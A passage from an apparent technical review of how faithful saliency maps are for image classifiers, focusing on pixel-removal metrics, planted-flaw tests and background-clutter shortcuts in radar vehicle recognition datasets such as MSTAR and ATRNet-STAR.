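Faithfulness scores may also rank methods differently from one image to the next, a weakness that Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) examined in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*. This research has the closest military connection, as the US Army Research Laboratory and the UK Ministry of Defence sponsored it, but it used ordinary photographs.

The researchers trained a network to 86% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. They compared the gradient, gradient times input, SHAP and deep Taylor decomposition (a relative of LRP), with an edge detector as a control. They removed up to 100 of the 1,024 pixels, one at a time, from each of 10,000 test images and scored the maps with the AOPC formula.

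They then treated each image as a judge who ranks the methods, and measured how well the judges agreed:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

This statistic, Krippendorff's alpha, is 1 if every image gives the same ranking and 0 if the rankings are random. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value in the study was 0.48, partly because the edge detector ranked low on most images. Without the edge detector, the highest value was 0.37. Replacing pixels with random colours instead of the mean colour lowered the highest value to 0.28.

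The average scores also depended on the fill colour and the order of removal. When the most important pixels were removed first, gradient times input scored best with the mean colour as the fill, and SHAP scored best with a random fill. Removing the least important pixels first reversed the ranking, and the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition scored best. Their maps give little importance to large areas of even colour, and painting over those areas with the mean colour removes little information. An edge detector would have the same advantage on an image of a vehicle in a plain field.

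Tomsett and colleagues tested one network and stress that their figures do not apply to every classifier. They used pixel flipping, which works on the same principle as the deletion and insertion procedures from RISE but is not identical to them. They showed that such scores can be this unreliable, and they advise users to run the same checks on their own model and data. *Inconsistency in Explanation Metrics*, a summary from DAIS, the defence research programme behind the study, puts the work at the lowest readiness level, with only initial experiments done. It presents reliable explanations as important for trust between people and machines in military coalitions.

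Variation between images matters more to the operator than the average score. Suppose method P has deletion scores of 0.10, 0.10 and 0.70 on three images, and method Q scores 0.35 on all three. P has the better average, 0.30 against 0.35, so a supplier could truthfully advertise it as more faithful. But if the howitzer is the third image, P's map is the one to distrust, and the operator can't see that from the screen.

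The software could compute a deletion score for the operator's own map, since 100 steps take only 100 runs of the classifier. But no agreed value separates a good score from a bad one. In the four-patch example, map A scored 0.39 or 0.63 depending on the fill, and an operator shown either number could not interpret it.

### Maps designed to score well

Once a field agrees on a score, researchers can build methods that optimise it. Møller and colleagues did this openly with Ra-NEM, which trains a second network to produce maps with high insertion and low deletion scores for the network being explained. During training, it switches at random between black, blur and noise as the fill value, so that the maps are not tuned to only one of them.

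On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, Ra-NEM had the highest average difference between the two scores. It came first on three of four networks and fifth on VGG-16. It also passed a weight randomization test, unlike some methods that do well on pixel-removal tests, and produced a map in about four milliseconds. Møller and colleagues openly assume, as their title suggests, that the scores measure faithfulness. If they do, this is the right way to obtain faithful maps.

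*Beyond Output Faithfulness* (Zhang and McMillan, 2025) introduces a method to test the assumption. The method searches for pixels that keep the class score high when only 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the image remains, and combines the results into one map. On ResNet-50, these maps had an insertion score of 0.849, compared with 0.566 for the best established method, but they were fragmented and noisy.

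To find out how the network had produced such high scores, Zhang and McMillan identified the channels in a late layer that supported its original prediction for each photograph. They switched channels off one at a time until the confidence had halved, then kept those channels off and ran the insertion test again. Maps from established methods kept between 36% and 46% of their score, while the optimized maps kept 79% on VGG-16 and 82% on ResNet-50. The pixels selected by the optimized maps were leading the network to the right class by a different internal route from the one it had used for the whole photograph, which Zhang and McMillan call pathway rerouting.

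They also ran the optimization on completely black images, and in 93% to 100% of attempts it still found patterns that made the networks output the requested class. A map can therefore get a high insertion score with pixels that would serve as "evidence" for almost anything.

The optimized maps' poor deletion scores were some warning of the problem, but ranking by insertion minus deletion would still have put them first on both ImageNet networks. On ResNet-50, their difference is 0.642, against 0.424 for Grad-CAM. Weight randomization would probably not reveal the problem either, because patterns found by optimizing a network's output depend heavily on its weights.

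Zhang and McMillan's remedy blocks any step of the optimization that would move the network's internal values further from those for the original image. Its strictest form reduced the success rate on black images to about 0.1% and still gave an insertion score of 0.590 on ResNet-50. One weakness of the channel test is that switching channels off may put the network in an unnatural state. A similar test that hid patches from a vision transformer did not distinguish the rerouted maps from those of two established methods. Zhang and McMillan think ROAD's filling might limit rerouting, but they did not try it.

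None of this shows that Ra-NEM's maps involve rerouting, and its training with several fill values may make rerouting harder. But if a supplier selects or tunes a method by its insertion score, that score is no longer independent evidence that the method is faithful.

### Removing a pixel from a radar image

No brightness value in a SAR image can stand for missing information. People tend to see a black square in a photograph as a missing piece of the picture, but in a SAR image black is a measurement, and calm water, smooth ground and radar shadow all look black.

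*On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (Schlegel and Hänsch, 2026) examines the consequences for flood detection. Schlegel and Hänsch trained a network to label each pixel of a satellite SAR image as water or dry land, using about 450 images from 11 floods. They then made occlusion maps by covering squares of 32 by 32 pixels with each of five kinds of fill and recording how the predicted probability of water changed in the rest of the flooded area. The last column of the table applies their findings to vehicle images, which the study did not cover.

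| Fill | Effect on the flood maps | Likely meaning in a vehicle image |
|---|---|---|
| Darkest value in the image channel | The network read it as water, and the maps marked mostly dry land as important | Radar shadow or smooth ground |
| Mean of dry land | Water helped the prediction in some scenes and hurt it in others | Flat, featureless ground |
| A value drawn from nearby pixels | Similar to the mean, but more uneven | Ground near the edges, more vehicle in the middle |
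| A patch from another image | Similar to the mean, with stronger contrasts | Clutter from another place, or part of another vehicle |
| The same pixels, shuffled | The maps marked mainly the shoreline | The same brightness without the shape |

The maps contradicted one another, although the network and the images were the same. When the darkest fill was used, dry land appeared important because each covered square resembled a small lake.

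Schlegel and Hänsch had the same difficulty when they checked the maps with a deletion test. They first used random noise as the fill, but the network classified the noisy squares as water, whatever had been there before, and no longer detected real water reliably. In the end they replaced water with the mean of dry land and dry land with the mean of water. Even in this test, the maps made with the darkest fill did badly. The network's output hardly changed as the regions ranked most important were removed, and fell sharply only when the test reached the water.

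Swapping the two classes works because there are only two. A classifier for ten vehicles has no natural opposite to "howitzer", so the tester must choose a fill that makes sense for the scene. The flood images suggest that black is a risky choice, because they include mountain shadows as dark as water. In a vehicle image, a black patch over the turret could look like an extension of the vehicle's shadow. The network might then lower its howitzer score because the shadow had changed shape, and the deletion test would attribute the drop to the turret. A black patch over the real shadow would change almost nothing, so the test would fail to detect the shadow's influence, as integrated gradients does with a black fill.

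Clutter from the same scene is a better fill for testing whether the network relies on the turret, because it shows what the radar might have recorded if only ground had been there. But the turret's shadow is still in the image, so no radar could have recorded the result. And if the network learned to recognise the ground at the test range, the new clutter adds more of the cue it relies on, like the fresh snow behind the husky. Covering the whole vehicle and its shadow removes the stray shadow but still adds that cue, and it no longer tests how a map ranks the pixels.

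## Tests on models with a known flaw

In a deletion test, the tester infers what a finished network relies on, but the fill value that replaces the deleted pixels affects the result. A tester can avoid this problem by deciding in advance what the network will rely on. They put a flaw into the training data, such as a watermark on every howitzer image, train a network that depends on it, and check whether the saliency map highlights the watermark. The tester then has a known correct answer to compare the map with, which they don't have for an ordinary classifier.

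### Planting the evidence

It is difficult to make sure that the network uses the planted feature. Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, addressed this by comparing two networks. They pasted ten kinds of object, such as dogs and backpacks, into ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and cornfields, to make 100,000 images. One network learned to name the object and the other to name the scene. When the researchers removed the objects, the scene network was right 95.5% of the time, slightly more often than before, while the object network dropped to 9.7%, about chance. A good attribution method should therefore give a dog much more importance in the object network than in the scene network.

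Grad-CAM showed the clearest difference of the saliency methods. It also did well on a series of scene networks that varied in how useful the dog was to them. When only the bamboo forest pictures contained a dog during training, removing the dog lowered accuracy on bamboo forests from 97% to 78%. When every scene contained one, accuracy fell only from 95% to 93%. Grad-CAM's scores for the dog closely tracked how useful it was, but guided backpropagation outlined the dog every time.

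In another test, Yang and Kim added a dog to photographs and adjusted the dog's pixels until the network's outputs were nearly the same with and without it. In over 80% of the photographs, most methods still gave the region much more importance than they had without the dog. Only Grad-CAM and the plain gradient did better. Some of these highlights may have been correct, because some parts of the dog could have raised the scores while others lowered them by the same amount. But an operator who saw the dog highlighted would probably conclude, wrongly, that it had affected the answer.

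In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a network on images that showed every bird against a sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The network could tell sky from bamboo with 97% accuracy when the pictures contained no animals. The researchers then compared the maps from 15 methods with two versions of the correct answer.

The strict version put all the importance on the background. Thirteen methods had a structural similarity (SSIM) of 0.44 to 0.70 with it, and the other two scored below 0.1. The lenient version took each method's own map of the empty background and removed the area of the animal. Scores against this version were between 0.78 and 0.98, which the researchers treat as evidence that the maps reveal the flaw. However, this test is easy to pass. An edge detector would probably score well too, because it would trace the same bamboo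 with or without the dog.

The maps were less useful for finding wrong labels. Adebayo and colleagues flipped 10% of the labels and compared maps of the same training picture from two networks, one trained with the correct label and one with the wrong label. The structural similarity (SSIM) of the two maps was between 0.73 and 0.99, depending on the method, where 1 means identical. Even a faithful map might not help here, because a network that has learned to call a particular dog a bird may still rely on the dog.

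The maps also showed little sign of a problem when an image was unlike anything in the network's training data. For pictures of clothing, gradient maps from a network trained on handwritten digits had an SSIM of 0.70 with those from a network trained on clothing, although the rank correlation was only 0.001. A vehicle classifier might likewise produce a plausible-looking map for a combine harvester, even if its training data included nothing similar.

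Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, found a problem with the bird-and-dog design. A network trained on those images could reach high accuracy from either the background or the animal alone, so a map that highlighted the dog might have been right. Because the background contains a dog-shaped hole, the network may have used the dog's outline even if a map marks only the background.

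Their solution was to make the original content useless. They took photographs of two similar bird species and reassigned the labels, keeping each one with probability r and flipping it otherwise. They then altered every picture that now had the first label and left the rest alone. The alteration was a watermark, a blurred border, a darkened centre, or a vertical stripe of noise or shifted colour. A network that ignores the alteration has an expected accuracy of at most

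max(r, 1 − r)

With r = 0.5 this is 50%, so a network that is right 95% of the time must be using the alteration. Nearly all the importance in a good map should then fall inside the region where the alteration can appear:

share = [sum of |s(i)| over that region] / [sum of |s(i)| over the whole image]

Here s(i) is the map's score for pixel i. The region is the same for both labels, because a network can also use the absence of a watermark.

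Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks this way, and 70 of them exceeded 95% accuracy. None of the five methods they tested (gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) consistently came close to a share of 100%. SHAP did best, with an average of 69% when the region covered 40% of the image, compared with about 40% for a map of random numbers. As the networks became more accurate during training, they had to rely more on the alteration, but the shares mostly rose only slightly or erratically.

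The maps often showed the presence of a watermark better than its absence. This could matter for vehicles, since a classifier may label one a truck partly because it has no turret, and a heat map has no obvious way to show that. SHAP also detected bold watermarks more easily than faint ones, although people most need help with the faint ones.

Zhou and colleagues advise developers to test a saliency method before using it on the real network, by training other networks that must use certain features and checking that the maps highlight them. *AttributionLab* (2023) proposes a similar check in a fully synthetic setting, where the correct answer is certain but the task may seem crude compared with real data. A method that passes on one task may still fail on another. Guided backpropagation highlighted the right object in Yona and Greenfeld's paired photographs, but it kept outlining the dog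 in Yang and Kim's images after the dog was no longer useful for classification. Yona and Greenfeld suggest choosing a method for each task, so the test for the howitzer classifier should use vehicle images.

### When nobody knows what to look for

In all these experiments, the tester knows where the flaw is, but an operator does not know whether there is one. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied both situations in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. In hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dog breeds, they tied one class to a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background.

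To confirm that a network had learned a flaw, the researchers added the flaw to images that the network had placed in other classes and counted how often its answer switched to the class tied to that flaw. They called a network flawed if the answer switched more than 85% of the time, and normal if it switched less than 10% of the time for all three flaws and every class.

For images with the tag, the table gives the average SSIM between each network's map and an ideal map that marks only the tag. A useful method should score high for the flawed network and low for the normal one.

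| Images | Network | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | Flawed | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Hand X-rays | Normal | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Knee X-rays | Flawed | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.76 |
| Knee X-rays | Normal | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Dog breeds | Flawed | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Dog breeds | Normal | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

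The maps highlight the tag when the network relies on it, but they also tend to highlight it when the network does not. For the gradient on dog breeds, the normal network's maps were slightly closer to the ideal than those of the network that relied on the tag. Large blank areas may account for part of the similarity, but a highlighted tag is still weak evidence that the network uses it.

A tester who suspects that a network relies on the tag can check without a map, by adding the tag to other images and seeing whether the answer changes. The researchers used this test to sort the networks. A map would be most valuable for finding a flaw that nobody has thought of.

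To imitate that situation, Adebayo and colleagues compared maps from flawed and normal networks on images without the flaw, since a tester who doesn't know about the tag has no reason to pick images that contain it. They conclude that the methods could not conclusively reveal an unknown flaw. For the tag, the SSIM between the two networks' maps was 0.64 to 0.75 with guided backpropagation and 0.32 to 0.42 with the other three methods. The researchers' rule of thumb is that 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, so the maps from those three methods did differ. But to notice the difference, a tester would need a normal network for comparison and would need to know how much the maps of two normal networks usually differ.

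*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic, with a subtitle suggesting that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown spurious correlations. But its approach also compares explanations from flawed and normal networks, and an operator has only one network.

The operator is slightly better placed than someone looking only at clean images, because the operator's image may well contain the flaw. If the map highlights a line of text in the corner, the operator will probably be suspicious. The blurred background was much harder to detect, and none of the methods reliably revealed it even to a tester who knew about it. Shortcuts in real vehicle data may be more like the blur than the text, because ordinary ground does not look out of place behind a vehicle.

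### Where is not why

An analyst can recognize a tag in the corner as a flaw by its location, because nothing there could be a good reason for the label, but can't do the same for a flaw on the vehicle. The network might output "2S1" because of the gun barrel, but it might also be responding to the paint, the sharpness of the image or the size of the vehicle. A faithful map could highlight the vehicle in all four cases.

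Suppose the crop has 16 cells. The howitzer fills four of them, each with a brightness of 8, and the ground cells have a brightness of 0. Network P responds to paint, and its score is the total brightness of all the cells. Network S responds to size, and its score is the number of cells brighter than 5. Covering one howitzer cell with black lowers P's score from 32 to 24 and S's from 4 to 3. Covering a ground cell changes neither score. After the display software rescales the two occlusion maps, they are identical, with four red cells on the howitzer and blue everywhere else.

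Both maps are faithful, but the networks make different mistakes. A small, shiny car that fills two cells with a brightness of 16 gets 32 from P, the same as the howitzer, but only 2 from S. A dull lorry that fills four cells with a brightness of 6 gets 4 from S, the same as the howitzer, but 24 from P. The operator cannot tell from the map which of these vehicles the network would confuse with a howitzer.

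The other two explanations are also hard to separate. A detailed map might highlight the barrel, but Grad-CAM's grid is too coarse for that. If the howitzer photographs in the training set came from a better camera, the network might have learned to recognise sharp edges. Most of the strong edges in the crop are on the vehicle, so the highlight would also be there. Such a network could fail if the drone carried a different camera.

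Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives the example of a dog picture whose saliency map for "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as its map for "transverse flute". The maps show where the supposed evidence is, but do not explain why it supports either class. Rudin criticises researchers for usually showing only the map for the correct class, because viewers then cannot see that other classes produce the same map. The maps could be identical for every class even if the network were always wrong.

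Some methods give different maps for different classes, but even these give identical maps for networks P and S when the class is the same.

### Scoring maps by human expectations

Many researchers nevertheless score a map by how well its highlights overlap with the object. One such score, relevance rank accuracy, is the fraction of the map's K highest-ranked pixels that lie on the object, where K is the number of pixels the object covers. This measures plausibility, and a faithful map should score badly on it in the bird-and-sky experiment because the network relied on the sky.

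A random saliency map gets an overlap score equal, on average, to the fraction of the image that the object covers. If a howitzer fills half the crop, a random map scores about 0.5, so a supplier's overlap score means little without the size of the object.

*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (Cedro and Chlebus, 2026) used this score and a related one to test whether saliency maps for larger networks highlight the relevant part of an image more accurately. The study covered five attribution methods and 11 networks with 7 million to 303 million parameters. The images were chest X-rays with marked Covid infections, photographs of cats and dogs, and chest X-rays with marked pneumothorax (air around a collapsed lung). In the table, AUC is the chance that a network scores a randomly chosen positive image higher than a randomly chosen negative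 one.

| Images | AUC | Marked area, also the approximate score of a random ranking | Relevance rank accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covid X-rays | 0.98–1.00 | 0.18 | 0.20–0.38 |
| Cats and dogs | 0.85–1.00 | 0.30 | 0.29–0.46 |
| Pneumothorax X-rays | 0.77–0.87 | 0.01 | 0.01–0.03 |

On the cat and dog images, all but one of the networks had an AUC of at least 0.98, yet many of their maps scored barely better than a random ranking. On the pneumothorax images, almost none of the top-ranked pixels lay in the marked area. Cedro and Chlebus suggest that the networks may have used cues elsewhere in the X-ray, but they note that small location errors matter more when the marked area is only 1.4% of the image. The maps may also have been unfaithful, and an overlap score cannot distinguish between these explanations.

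Network size made little difference to the scores. In 90 comparisons within families of networks, the largest network had the best score in 11, smaller ones matched or beat it in 31, and the other 48 showed no significant difference. Even the significant differences were mostly negligible to small. Pretraining on a large set of other images improved the scores in only 15 of 60 comparisons. A supplier therefore cannot assume that a larger or more accurate classifier will produce better-placed maps, and better placement would not prove the maps more faithful.

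Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models*, tested the link between plausibility and faithfulness more directly. They made attention maps from people's eye movements and scored these maps on deletion and insertion, as if they were a network's saliency maps. The people did not know how the networks worked.

The researchers used 144 photographs from 18 classes to test maps for the classifiers ResNet-50 and Xception. The human maps were less faithful than those from Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++. Maps from people who had to explain a label were more faithful than maps from people who only named the object, perhaps because explaining made them look at more of the object. The networks seem to have relied partly on features that people did not look at.

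The result was different for object detectors, which find objects in a scene and draw boxes around them. People searched street scenes for cars, trucks and buses, and the researchers compared maps of the people's attention with existing saliency methods for two detectors, YOLOv5s and Faster R-CNN. The attention maps had better insertion scores in most cases for both detectors, and better deletion scores for YOLOv5s. Two saliency methods had better deletion scores for Faster R-CNN, but the researchers doubt those scores because the maps were so fragmented.

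Liu and colleagues conclude that people and detectors may use similar features. The human maps may also have compared well because the detectors' ordinary Grad-CAM maps were noisy and highlighted many areas away from the vehicles. The smoothness of the human maps may have helped too, because the insertion test tends to give broad highlights higher scores.

Even for detectors, a map's similarity to human attention poorly predicted its faithfulness. The correlation between similarity and the insertion score was 0.18 for YOLOv5s and 0.09 for Faster R-CNN, and neither detector showed a significant correlation with the deletion score. A correlation of 0.18 accounts for only about 3% of the variation in insertion scores between maps.

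The researchers also built a version of Grad-CAM with eight adjustable parameters and trained it to imitate the human maps. For the detectors, the training generally made its maps more human-like and more faithful. For the classifiers, it made them more human-like but usually slightly less faithful. If the same holds for the howitzer classifier, a supplier who tunes its maps to match where analysts look could make them more convincing but less faithful.

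## What radar vehicle classifiers rely on

Most public research on recognising military vehicles by radar uses MSTAR, a set of images that American government laboratories collected in 1995 and 1996. The dataset has an unintended flaw in that the ground around a vehicle is a strong clue to which vehicle it is. A network can use this clue to score well while learning less about vehicles than its score suggests. Researchers have warned about the problem since 2004, and some of their evidence comes from saliency maps.

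### Vehicle, shadow and clutter

A SAR classifier usually works on a chip, a small square cut from a larger radar image around one vehicle. An MSTAR chip measures 128 by 128 pixels and has a resolution of about 30 centimetres. The vehicle appears as a cluster of bright points in the middle, with its dark radar shadow behind it. The rest is clutter, a grainy texture produced by radar returns from the ground and objects around the vehicle.

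The standard test has ten classes: the 2S1 howitzer, the T-62 and T-72 tanks, the BMP-2 infantry fighting vehicle, three wheeled armoured vehicles (BRDM-2, BTR-60 and BTR-70), the ZSU-23-4 anti-aircraft gun, the ZIL-131 truck and the D7 bulldozer. The training and test chips differ in little except the radar's depression angle, its angle below the horizontal, which is 17° for training and 15° for testing. Eight of the ten classes consist of a single vehicle. For the 2S1, for example, Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf (2020), in *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery*, list 299 training chips and 274 test chips, all of one howitzer with the serial number b01. They also count the background among MSTAR's major flaws, because recognition rates can be high even when the target is missing from the image.

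The scenes are all flat grassland, but Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, point out that the height, density and moisture of the plants change the radar return. They measure one effect with the signal-to-clutter ratio, in decibels:

SCR = 20 × log10(average brightness of the vehicle / average brightness of the clutter)

The ratio of a vehicle's brightness to that of its surroundings is 12 dB if the vehicle is four times as bright and 9.5 dB if it is three times as bright. In MSTAR this ratio differs between classes, but each class has a similar ratio in the training and test chips. A network that has learned how bright the ground is around each class of vehicle can therefore use that to classify the test chips.

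Differences between collection sites may also help a network classify vehicles from clutter. *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Ramirez, Overman and colleagues, 2026) uses MSTAR images of the BMP-2, BTR-60 and BTR-70 collected at Redstone Arsenal in 1995, and images of the other vehicles collected at Eglin Air Force Base in 1996. But with ten equally common classes, a network that recognised only the site could reach at most 20% accuracy, compared with 10% by chance, by naming one class for each site. Much higher accuracy from clutter alone would require the clutter to differ between vehicles at the same site.

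A classifier may also rely on traces of file conversion. Ramirez and colleagues' model made most of its errors on the BMP-2 and BTR-70, the only two vehicles whose images the researchers had converted to JPEG themselves. They suspect that the model learned to recognise either the conversion or the site where the images were taken. The conversion seems more likely, because the BTR-60 images came from the same site and were not a major source of errors, but the researchers tested neither explanation.

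### From early warnings to masked images

Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, traces the first warnings about clutter to Schumacher and Rosenbach (2004) and Schumacher and Schiller (2005). They found that several recognition methods scored well by exploiting identical clutter in the training and test images, and warned against expecting similar results in real conditions. In 2018, F. Zhou, Wang and colleagues trained a network on clutter alone, and it was right more than 40% of the time.

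In the same year, Heiligers and Huizing applied Grad-CAM to a network with 97.6% accuracy. According to Shaya, they found that the network relied on clutter for six of the ten classes. They also cut the chips into regions and reported 97.2% accuracy from the vehicle alone and 77.0% from the shadow alone. The vehicle was therefore enough for nearly perfect accuracy, even though the maps for most classes highlighted the ground.

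By contrast, Panati, Wagner and Brüggenwirth (2022) used Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP on a network trained on MSTAR and concluded that it relied only on the target, not on clutter. The two networks may really have differed, since training and image preparation affect how much a network uses clutter. But the maps can't settle the question, because a map that highlights the vehicle is weak evidence that clutter had no influence.

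Developers can also explain away a saliency map that highlights the ground around a vehicle. *A multi-weight self-matching visual explanation for cnns on sar images* reports that Grad-CAM sometimes highlighted the background of SAR chips. The paper attributes this to the unusual way radar forms images and treats it as a weakness of Grad-CAM. That may be right, but a network that relied on background clutter would produce the same highlights.

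Masking parts of the image tests the network more directly. In *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis*, Belloni, Aouf and colleagues took a trained network with 98% accuracy and, without retraining it, blacked out the vehicle, shadow or clutter in every test chip. The table gives the network's accuracy in per cent for five of the classes and for all ten together.

| Visible regions | 2S1 | BTR-70 | T-72 | ZIL-131 | ZSU-23-4 | All classes |
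|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97 | 100 | 97 | 97 | 99 | 98 |
| Shadow and clutter | 5 | 29 | 0 | 97 | 4 | 27 |
| Vehicle and clutter | 97 | 98 | 94 | 74 | 72 | 65 |
| Vehicle and shadow | 4 | 5 | 17 | 34 | 99 | 33 |
| Vehicle only | 3 | 6 | 16 | 36 | 99 | 34 |
| Shadow only | 1 | 2 | 0 | 48 | 4 | 16 |
| Clutter only | 8 | 70 | 0 | 97 | 4 | 23 |

Hiding the clutter lowered accuracy almost as much as hiding the vehicle. For the howitzer, accuracy fell from 97% to 4% without the clutter and to 5% without the vehicle, so the network apparently needed both. Hiding the shadow had the smallest effect overall, although Belloni and colleagues note that blacking out a region that is already dark changes little. They also suggest that some of the clutter's influence may be legitimate, because radar waves that bounce between the vehicle and the ground can leave traces of the vehicle's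 shape outside its outline.

To get a single number for each region, Li and colleagues computed Shapley values with the vehicle, shadow and clutter as the three features. When they hid a region, they filled it with faint noise instead of black.

The same calculation works on Belloni and colleagues' accuracies for all classes, if we assume that a completely black chip scores 10%. Three regions can be added in six orders. The clutter comes first in two of them and adds 13 points. It adds 31 points when it comes second after the vehicle, 11 when it comes second after the shadow, and 65 in each of the two orders where it comes last:

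clutter = (2 × 13 + 31 + 11 + 2 × 65) / 6 = 33 points

By the same method, the vehicle adds 41.5 points and the shadow 13.5. The shares are 47% for the vehicle, 38% for the clutter and 15% for the shadow. Li and colleagues report similar shares for A-ConvNet, a small network designed for SAR: 45% for the vehicle, 36% for the clutter and 20% for the shadow. The results agree even though Li and colleagues used a different network, a different fill and the class score instead of accuracy, but some of the agreement may be luck.

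Across eight networks, the clutter's share ranged from 27% for AM-CNN to 50% for ConvNeXt-Tiny. ConvNeXt-Tiny also had the best test accuracy, at 98.2%, compared with 97.2% for AM-CNN. A buyer comparing these two on accuracy alone would choose the one that relied more on the clutter.

To test their explanation, Li and colleagues rescaled the clutter to give each chip a random vehicle-to-clutter ratio between 11 and 14 dB, making the vehicle about 3.5 to 5 times as bright as the ground. This lowered the clutter's share, so brightness was part of the cause. The larger networks still relied on the clutter, probably because rescaling leaves its texture intact.

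### A newer benchmark and a larger network

MSTAR is old and small, so its flaw might matter little for newer systems. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025) introduced a much larger dataset meant to replace it, with 40 types of civilian vehicle in several kinds of scene. Shaya tested both datasets.

Shaya trained separate copies of ConvNeXt-Small, a modern image network, on whole chips, on chips with a black square over the vehicle (background-only), and on chips blacked out everywhere outside that square (target-only). Shaya tested each copy on chips masked the same way as its training chips, so the black areas were not new at test time. The square was the same size for every chip in a given test, so it could not reveal the vehicle's size.

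Shaya repeated part of the experiment with SARATR-X, a foundation model (a large network pretrained on a broad collection of images and then adapted to a task). SARATR-X was pretrained on about 180,000 SAR images, and ConvNeXt on photographs. The figures are percentages averaged over three training runs.

| Test | Network | Whole chip | Background only | Target only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR | ConvNeXt | 99.1 | 73.3 | 98.5 |
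| MSTAR | SARATR-X | 99.1 | 79.2 | – |
| ATRNet-STAR, familiar scenes | ConvNeXt | 90.8 | 63.3 | 87.3 |
| ATRNet-STAR, familiar scenes | SARATR-X | 91.3 | 67.5 | – |
| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes | ConvNeXt | 22.8 | 6.9 | 30.8 |
| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes | SARATR-X | 16.8 | 6.0 | 26.1 |

Random guessing would give 10% on MSTAR and 2.5% on ATRNet-STAR. In the background-only test on MSTAR, a 96-pixel square covered the vehicle, leaving a frame of clutter only 16 pixels wide. A 64-pixel square gave 74.9%, only slightly more, so the clue extends well beyond the ground next to the vehicle. At a depression angle of 15°, a shadow is nearly four times as long as the vehicle is tall, so its tip may stick out from under the smaller square and perhaps the larger one, which could inflate the scores a little. But a small network without pretraining reached 39.9% from a frame only 8 pixels wide.

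The high background-only score on ATRNet-STAR's familiar scenes may be partly because the dataset's creators split the chips at random, with 70% for training and 30% for testing. Shaya warns that chips of the same vehicle from neighbouring directions are near-duplicates, and a random split puts such pairs on both sides. The background-only network may therefore have recognised patches of ground from training chips taken at almost the same angle. The vehicle's position in the chip explains very little of the score, since a network given only the position of the square scored 5.2%.

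The networks were trained on scenes of sandstone and bare soil, then tested on new scenes of a factory area, a city and woodland. ConvNeXt's accuracy on whole chips fell from 96.8% in the training scenes to 22.8% in the new ones. The target-only copy reached 30.8% and was more accurate in all three new scenes. The background had helped the network in familiar scenes but reduced its accuracy in new ones.

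The background accounts for only a small part of the fall, however, because the target-only copy also dropped, from 94.7% to 30.8%. Some of this drop may still be due to the ground, which the target-only images did not fully exclude. The visible square was 80 pixels wide and the median box around a vehicle was 45 by 45 pixels, so about two thirds of the visible area was typically shadow and nearby ground. The vehicles may also reflect radar differently among buildings and trees.

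### Whether the networks use the clue

A background-only network has to use the ground because its input contains nothing else, but a network trained on whole MSTAR chips could ignore everything outside a 64-pixel square and still score about 98.5%. The background-only network's 73.3% accuracy therefore proves that the clutter contains information about the class, but not that the whole-chip network, which scores 99.1%, uses it.

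The same caution applies to the claim that SARATR-X relies more on the background than ConvNeXt does. Its background-only scores are four to six points higher, which shows that it can extract more from the ground when given nothing else. This may be because it was pretrained to fill in hidden parts of SAR images, which are mostly terrain. Shaya suggests this explanation but did not test it. Results on the new scenes are a better indication of what the whole-chip networks use. Removing the background from those scenes raised SARATR-X's score by 9.3 points and ConvNeXt's by 8.0, a much smaller difference than in the background-only scores.

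Belloni and colleagues' masks test what a trained network uses, but a vehicle on a black background is unlike the images the network was trained on. Unfamiliar images like this seem to explain some of their results. The network correctly classified 70% of the BTR-70 chips when only the clutter was visible, but only 29% when the shadow was visible too. Restoring part of the real image should not lower accuracy that much. The ZIL-131 score of 97% without a vehicle or shadow may not mean much either, because the researchers suspect that the network defaults to "ZIL" when its confidence is low. It may likewise have defaulted to "ZSU" for many vehicles on black, which would explain the 99% for that class.

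Default answers cannot explain every result. With only the clutter visible, the network labelled 97% of the ZIL chips "ZIL" and 70% of the BTR-70 chips "BTR-70", so it must have told the two sets apart without seeing a vehicle. It could have used the outline of the blacked-out area, since these masks followed the shape of the vehicle and its shadow. Shaya's square masks remove that outline, and the class can still be identified from the background.

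Retraining on masked chips shows that a network can identify the vehicle from the clutter even when the mask reveals no outline. Masking the chips given to an already trained network shows that its answers depend heavily on the clutter, although the black fill may cause part of the effect. Together, the two kinds of test make it likely that networks trained on whole MSTAR chips use the clutter to classify vehicles, but they do not reliably measure how much the networks rely on it.

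Two other results support this conclusion, and neither involved blacking out parts of the test images. Geng and colleagues, whose work Shaya cites, replaced the clutter in test chips with other clutter, and accuracy fell to between 50% and 60%. The replacement clutter was real radar return, though the join may have looked unnatural. In Shaya's new scenes, the whole-chip network was given unaltered images and still did worse than the network that was given no background. If the whole-chip network had not used the background, the two should have scored about the same.

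These results concern public benchmarks. A military system trained on varied images of many vehicles in many places may depend on clutter much less, but its accuracy on familiar scenes would not show how much it relies on clutter.

### What the maps contributed

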